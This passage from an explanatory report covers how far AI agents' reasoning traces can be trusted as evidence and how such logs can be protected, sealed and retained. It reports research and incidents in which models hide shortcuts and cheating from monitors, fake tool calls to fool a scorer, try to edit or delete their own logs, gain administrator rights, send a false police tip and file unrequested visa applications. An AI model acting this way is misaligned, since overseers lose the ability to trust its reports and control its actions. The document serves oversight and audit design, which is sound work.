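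Google later produced a similar effect by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

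If a model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, its traces would mention about 89 at the start and 80 at the end. An investigator who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the traces would conclude that the model was taking slightly fewer, when it was taking about a quarter more.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The traces in the penalised run became less reliable but were still useful, since they mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end.

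OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident while training several models it released. Carroll, Korbak and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of information in those models' traces, though they could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) They still expect that enough pressure would make traces less useful. Their finding is compatible with Google's result, because a weak or infrequent penalty may do little. OpenAI showed a draft of the paper to Redwood Research, whose *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* credits the company with revising it to address the most important criticisms.

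### Traces can mislead without a penalty

Excluding the reasoning trace from the reward does not always keep it useful for monitoring. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three openly available models with deliberately faulty rewards that depended only on the final output. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another had the model compare two answers that people liked equally, and gave a higher reward for favouring Google Gemini's answer over Claude's. The third rewarded code that passed some of its tests but failed at least one.

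Copies of the same models showed the unwanted behaviour 5% of the time on average when trained with correct rewards and 87% when trained with the faulty ones. Another model read the traces and flagged only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit, although their traces were mainly about staying within it.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about its instructions, which did not mention what the reward favoured. The reward flatly contradicted the word limit in the instructions, which is artificial. But after the researchers removed the limit, the traces were still, on average, poor guides to what the model would do.

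*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also reports that traces became less revealing in two of three training environments even when the reward depended on the task alone. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made traces less revealing in all three. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two runs that differed only in whether they used an ordinary setting that limits how far training can move a model from its starting point. The model learned to take shortcuts in both runs, but its reasoning matched its conduct only in the run without that setting. Two runs can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an outsider who knows nothing about a model's training can't tell how reliable its traces are.

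#### Repairing a trace

Some training makes traces more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it from a monitor. It cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded traces that made the model's output easier to predict. For each task, their software compared how likely an output was after its own trace with how likely it was after the model's other traces for that task. A trace that fitted any of the outputs therefore earned little reward.

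After this training, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks. The monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other solutions. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

Yan and Hewitt tried a different repair. They had another model work out from the training records what the faulty reward favoured, then used its description to train models to mention this in their traces. The share of cases flagged rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also increased for models trained with correct rewards.

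#### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

A trace can also be incomplete because the model did not need to write its reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news story from 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's tests of this with mathematics problems. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Misreading an email takes far less reasoning than that, so an agent could make the valve-seal error without leaving a sign in the trace.

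The problem is likely to grow. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

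### Developers' policies

OpenAI aims to avoid grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues wrote that the accidents had not changed this policy. Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the affected training run as an example of why Google has this policy.

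Anthropic has also accidentally trained against reasoning traces more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the ability to monitor reasoning, so preserving that ability was not a top priority for the company. OpenAI has more at stake because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments that its systems are safe enough.

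Accidents at three leading developers show that a written policy is not enough. OpenAI found its accident with a new automated system that checks training runs. Developers should run such checks routinely before releasing a model, while they can still repeat the training.

### Where the cockpit comparison fails

Aviation restricts the use of cockpit recordings partly so that pilots will keep speaking openly. The case for not penalising traces is similar, since a record stays more informative if the people who hold it do not use it to punish. But a model, unlike a pilot who holds back, need not expect or fear consequences to leave admissions out of its trace. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common, and leaving out admissions can be such a trait.

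This difference affects who needs to be kept away from the record. A pilot who hears that a court has released a recording may say less on the next flight. A judge who reads the purchasing agent's trace does not change what the model writes next, unless someone uses the case in training. Keeping the model open is therefore no reason to withhold traces from courts, though protecting the privacy of people like Tomas may be.

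A promise to the model would also achieve nothing, so the restriction has to bind the developer and the software that calculates rewards. Breaking it by accident does as much damage as breaking it on purpose. But researchers can measure the damage by training two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, which is impossible with pilots.

However, being read can affect what models write. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked tool calls to deceive a scorer, though they mostly didn't alter their reasoning to do so.

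A lawsuit can also influence how a developer trains later models to write traces. If the agent's developer lost a case because of a line such as "Go ahead" in entry 4 of the factory's log, its managers might want the next model to stop writing such lines. They would be most tempted to penalise traces just after a trace had proved useful to someone else.

### Keeping traces and training on them

Even imperfect traces are worth keeping for risky work, but they should not be the only evidence of an important step. If models write down less of their reasoning, records of what they read and did will matter more.

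A ban on all use of traces in training would be too broad, because every attempt in reinforcement learning includes a trace. A better rule would stop developers from lowering a reward because a trace admits misconduct. It should also stop them from discarding attempts with incriminating traces and training the next model on the rest, since this too would favour innocent-looking traces. Research like that of Anwar and colleagues could be exempt if the developer tests whether the traces still match the model's conduct.

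Developers can still act on what they read in a trace. If they learn from it that the purchasing agent skips checks, they can lower the reward for orders placed without a check, which they can identify from the tool calls. In the example above, reducing that reward from 10 points to 5 would make checking the best choice whatever the trace contained.

Developers should also publish any breach of the rule, because a company that buys an agent cannot inspect its training. Voluntary disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by September 2026 safety researchers were saying OpenAI's own Astra reasoned less in visible text.

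### How far to trust a trace

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that current models' reasoning traces are often meaningfully correlated with their internal computation, but are not guaranteed to reflect it perfectly. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier research, adds that the match depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good average result therefore does not show that a particular trace is accurate.

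An admission of misconduct generally deserves more weight than an innocent explanation, because the penalties in these experiments removed admissions. If prosecutors suspected the factory of inflating its order, clearing the company on the misreading in entry 4 alone would therefore be risky. The buyer's instruction in entry 1 is better evidence of her intent, because she wrote it herself and no training process shaped it.

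Investigators can also test whether a trace affected the outcome. Researchers have shortened a model's reasoning or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. In the factory's case, an investigator could rerun the agent with "500" in place of "5,000" in its trace. If the agent still ordered 5,000 seals, the written reasoning probably did not determine the quantity.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use another test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar situation, and they found that models' explanations of themselves do help. According to entry 4, the agent did not check with Tomas because he was away. To test this, the investigator could change the email thread so that Tomas was at his desk, and run the agent many times with each version. If the agent consulted him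 much more often when he was available, that would support the explanation. Both tests require someone to have kept the model version and the inputs.

Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for recording its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models do not acknowledge the influence of the reasoning in their traces. A later explanation is new text from the model, so a court should not treat it as a memory of the event.

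Before relying on a trace, a court should ask the developer whether the model's reward ever depended on what its traces contained, and whether the log holds the full trace or a summary. If the developer cannot answer, the trace can still suggest where to look, but the company should have to support an innocent explanation with other evidence.

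## Technical ways to limit who can read a log and for how long

A court that relies on a reasoning trace has to trust that nobody changed it after the agent wrote it. Software can reveal such changes, restrict who reads the trace, and make it unreadable after a set date.

### Hash chains

A hash is a code computed from a text, and it changes completely if a single character of the text changes. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do. The system stores a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and the entry's own hash in each row of its log.

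Three entries from the pump factory's log might look like this, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Approval request | 5,000 seals, €4,500 | 7c1e | b93a |
| 6. Approval | Accept | b93a | 2f60 |
| 7. Order | 5,000 seals, €4,500 | 2f60 | e8d4 |

Suppose the supervisor wants it to look as if she approved only 500 seals, so she alters entry 5.

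1. The checking software recomputes the code for entry 5 and gets 51c7 instead of b93a, which exposes the change.
2. If she also replaces the stored code with 51c7, entry 6 still gives b93a as the previous code.
3. If she recomputes entries 6 and 7 as well, the chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in e8d4.

Only someone who has kept e8d4 elsewhere can catch her at the last step. The factory should therefore send its latest code every hour to an outsider, such as its auditor, who can hold it without seeing any of the log.

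Storage and computing time are no reason to do without a chain. *Soei* (2026), which tests a recorder for coding agents, stored five months of one developer's agent activity in a 15 MB chain. A laptop checked the chain in a third of a second.

#### What a valid chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent falsify its own log as it ran. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

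Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. People often miss changes like these. In a separate test, panels of three readers identified 37% of the records that Dai and colleagues had altered, and wrongly suspected 10% of the intact ones.

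Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a better check of the same log would not reveal an omitted action. If an agent sends a forbidden email and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have produced had it never sent the email, so nothing in the log can show which happened. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a signed, valid log lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four.

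A second record that the agent's software does not write can reveal alterations to the software's own log. Dai and colleagues separately recorded the messages between the software and the model, then compared that record with the log. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 intact records. This is strong evidence because they fixed the comparison rules before those records existed.

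Some entries already have a second record. The supplier's system shows the order in entry 7, and the mail server may show which emails the agent opened. The only other copy of the reasoning trace in entry 4 may be the model provider's, and zero data retention would remove it. The factory could create its own second record by sending all traffic to the model through a gateway run by a different team. The gateway could keep only a hash of each message, which is enough to detect a missing or altered message without storing another copy of Tomas's doctor's note.

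### Storage the agent cannot change

A log is easy to falsify if the agent can overwrite it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four personal agents that run on a user's computer. In all four, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. An attacker who takes over such an agent by email may therefore also get past the controls protecting its log.

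During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents worked out that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers. METR found that a few tried, although the agents had correctly concluded that these files were not the main record.

The purchasing agent should be able to add entries to its log but not change or delete them. For records kept for legal compliance, *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends write-once storage, which locks a file until a set date. But if the doctor's note is stored there unprotected, the factory can't remove it until that date.

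### Replacing names with tokens

The factory can remove some private details before it stores an entry. Software could replace "Tomas" with a token such as P-83d1, computed from his name and a secret key. He would get the same token every time, so an engineer could see that the person who asked for 500 seals was also the person who was away, without learning his name. If the token were computed from the name alone, anybody could compute the tokens for every name on the staff list and look for a match. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of privacy in exported agent records, cites an older tool, Crypto-PAn, that does the same for internet addresses in network logs.

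Passwords and other secrets are harder to find because people and agents put them in ordinary text. In the unfiltered records that *Soei* examined, 1,326 entries contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Only 44 were in people's prompts. The rest were in the agents' messages and tool calls, because agents repeat secrets they have read. The same search found none in records that had been filtered before storage. That is a good result for secrets with a recognisable format, but a filter that looks for access keys won't catch private information in ordinary sentences, such as a mention of surgery.

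*SlotGuard* (2026) makes the replacement earlier, before text leaves for the model provider, and restores the real values when the agent needs them, so the provider's copy is protected too. According to the paper, heavy redaction disrupts the agent's work, while light redaction lets private details through. Redaction could also hide the cause of the error from investigators. If a filter had replaced both 500 and 5,000 with "number", nobody could tell from the log that the agent had confused them. Replacing "surgery" with "health reason" would do less damage, because the trace would still show why the agent thought Tomas was unavailable.

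### Deleting a key to make content unreadable

Encryption scrambles a text so that only someone with the right key can read it. If each entry has its own key, the factory can erase the doctor's note by deleting one key. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including those in backups and write-once storage. The factory would also have to delete the key to entry 4, because the trace repeats the news about surgery.

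Deleting the entries themselves would break the hash chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests either keeping enough of the old codes to go on checking the chain or accepting a date before which nobody can check it. *aiAuthZ* keeps the codes by clearing the encrypted content of old rows but leaving the rows in place, and it adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still works because each row's code depends on a hash of the content rather than the content itself.

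That leaves a small gap, because someone who suspects that the trace said "Tomas is away after surgery" could check by hashing that sentence and comparing the result with the stored hash. The factory can prevent this by adding a long random number to each short text before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the key.

Separate keys also allow partial disclosure. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose one event at a time, so a judge could read entry 4 without the full email thread. But deleting or withholding a key doesn't protect text that someone has already decrypted and copied.

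### Splitting a key

If one manager holds the key, that manager alone decides who can read the log. The factory can instead split the key into three shares so that any two together will open the content. Adi Shamir published a standard method for this in 1979, which can be illustrated with a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 42. The software picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 5*x*. It gives each of the three holders one point on the line: (1, 47), (2, 52) and (3, 57). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read the key at *x* = 0. One point does not reveal the key, because many lines pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require all three holders to agree, the software would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

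The factory could give the shares to its data protection officer, a staff representative and an outside safety investigator. If any two of the three shares are enough, an investigation can go ahead when one holder is ill or refuses. The holders need different interests, because two managers who report to the same director would probably agree to whatever the director wanted. The factory should also use a separate split key for each task, because whoever combines the shares can keep the resulting key. That key would then open only the log of the valve-seal order.

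### Recording every reading

The service that releases the keys is the best place to record who has read the log. When an engineer asks for entries 3 and 4 and gives a reason, the service records her name, the time, the entries and the reason before it unlocks the text. She can't open sealed content without leaving a record unless she breaks into the service or already has a key. A hash chain can protect these records too.

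Canada's locomotive rules require railways to show such records to their crews every month. Tomas could similarly get a notice that an engineer had opened his email on 4 March to investigate a fault. In a criminal investigation, the notice might have to be delayed. The record would show that the engineer opened the email, but not whether she then photographed her screen.

### Identification and copies elsewhere

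Removing names does not always hide people's identities, as critics said of the anonymised ChatGPT conversations. At the factory, "P-83d1 is away after surgery" identifies Tomas to anyone who knows who had surgery that month.

The factory also controls only its own copy. The model provider, the email host and the supplier may each hold records of the same events, and deleting the factory's keys does not erase those records. Investigators also find it hard to join such scattered records together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems, and it regards matching logs across organisations as an unsolved problem. A shared identifier for each task would help, but it would also make logs stolen from two companies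 easier to combine.

### Which records would have survived?

A record survives if its retention period is at least as long as the time between the event and the day someone stops deletion. The table shows a rough test of three retention periods against the incidents of 2026. It assumes that deletion stopped on the day the company found the event. For OpenAI, it uses 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the attack.

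| Record | Age when found | 30 days | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 7–9 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator rights over the internal software library, 26 June | 24 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI agent first tries to reach the internet through that library, 8 May | 73 days | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Claude model sends false police tip, 18 July | 72 days | Lost | Kept | Kept |
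| Claude agents file 19 visa applications, August | At most 69 days | Uncertain | Kept | Kept |
| Claude agent files one visa application, May | At most 161 days | Uncertain | Kept | Kept |
| Claude model enters an outside system, January | 182–242 days | Lost | Lost | Kept |

The visa rows are uncertain because Anthropic's announcement gives only the latest possible date of discovery. The January row is a range because only the months are known, but six months would have been too short whatever the exact dates were.

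With 30 days of logs, OpenAI could have studied the attack but not how the behaviour began. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to an agent that could not open the Google Drive links in a spreadsheet task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the software library and accidentally left a file in the library. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others began to reply.

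Acting on an early warning could have saved those records without a longer retention period. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed some disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. The record from 8 May was then 18 days old. If that observation had automatically stopped deletion, the whole history would have survived even under a 30-day limit. By the next warning, a security alert on 27 June, the record was 50 days old.

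Victims may need their logs for less time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, which was at most five days after the main attack began.

This test favours short periods, because it includes only incidents that somebody found. An incident that takes two years to notice could not be in the table yet. If a company has already deleted the log, it may never find the incident.

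Keeping logs for longer exposes more people. If the factory's agent handles 100 tasks a day, a thief who copies the log gets records of 3,000 tasks under a 30-day limit, about 18,000 under a six-month limit and 36,500 under a one-year limit. Keeping everything for a year would have saved every record in the table, but it would also have exposed about twelve times as many tasks as a 30-day limit.

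### A schedule for the purchasing agent

Different parts of a log can have different retention periods. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. Some products make this harder, such as a Grafana monitoring service that applies one period to all conversation content, although metrics and traces stored separately can have their own. That period is 30 days by default and can be set between 14 days and a year, according to the service's documentation, *Data handling and privacy*.

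For the factory, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Part of the log | Contents | Protection | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and order details | Times, model version, tools, addresses contacted, approval decision, quantity, price, hashes | Names replaced with tokens | Two years |
| Instructions and reasoning | The buyer's request, the reasoning trace, the approval request, the reply | Sealed with a split key | 90 days |
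| Copies of emails and files | The thread with Tomas, including the doctor's note | Sealed with a split key | 30 days |
| Incident file | All of the above for a flagged task and related ones | Sealed with a split key | Until the investigation ends, with a review every 90 days |

Ninety days would have been enough for the police tip and OpenAI's first warning sign, but not for the January case. In that case, the metadata would still have shown which outside system the model contacted, but not why. Keeping metadata for two years is a judgement based on its lower privacy risk and on the fact that some incidents may take longer to find. For a hiring agent covered by the EU's AI Act, everything in the required log would have to be kept for at least six months.

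Suppose the agent places its order on 1 March. The system deletes the key to the email copies on 31 March and the key to the reasoning trace on 30 May. The hash of the email thread remains, so if Tomas still has the thread in his mailbox, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the text the agent read.

If the warehouse complains on 20 March about 4,500 unwanted seals, the complaint should stop all these deletions automatically. An unusually large order or a blocked connection to an outside address should do the same. This hold on deletion has to cover earlier tasks and other agents too, since the first sign of trouble may be in a log nobody has complained about. The hold could lapse after 14 days unless a person confirms it, so that false alarms don't lead to permanent storage. If nobody complains and the supplier sues on 1 July, the log will show what the agent ordered and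 who approved it, but the explanation will have been deleted.

A court can order the holders to combine their shares to open any log covered by this schedule, or order the factory to suspend deletion so that the log is kept longer. If the factory has already destroyed a key, a court order cannot restore it.

### Who may read the purchasing agent's log?

Ordering too many valve seals is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the table below uses a case in which the agent ordered the wrong kind and a pump leaked and scalded a customer. **T** marks a limit that software can enforce, and **L** marks one that depends only on law, a contract or company rules.

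| Reader | What they may read | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Support engineer | Metadata, and entries 3 to 5 with names replaced (T) | An open fault report, two key holders' agreement and access that expires after a day (T) |
| Employer | Metadata and order details (T) | No use in discipline except for deliberate wrongdoing (L) |
| Safety investigator | The complete log of the incident and related tasks (T) | One other key holder's agreement (T) |
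| Regulator | The records its legal powers cover (L) | A request with reasons (L) |
| Injured customer | The order, the approval and any content a judge finds necessary (L) | The judge's private review, and use only in her case (L) |
| Prosecutor | The records covered by a warrant or subpoena (L) | Any limits on use set by statute or the court (L) |

Limits on the three outsiders at the bottom depend on law because these readers will normally receive a copy, and the factory's software can't control what they do with it. The software can still record what the factory handed over and when.

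The limits marked T depend on how well the factory controls its administrators. An administrator who can change the software could give a manager access to entry 4 before the system seals it. Having an outside company encrypt entries as they arrive would make this harder, but the factory would have to trust that company with the text.

The employer's promise not to use the log for discipline is the weakest limit in the table. No software can stop managers who have read an incident report from acting on it months later. The supervisor who approved the order would need a rule she could enforce, such as a term in her contract.
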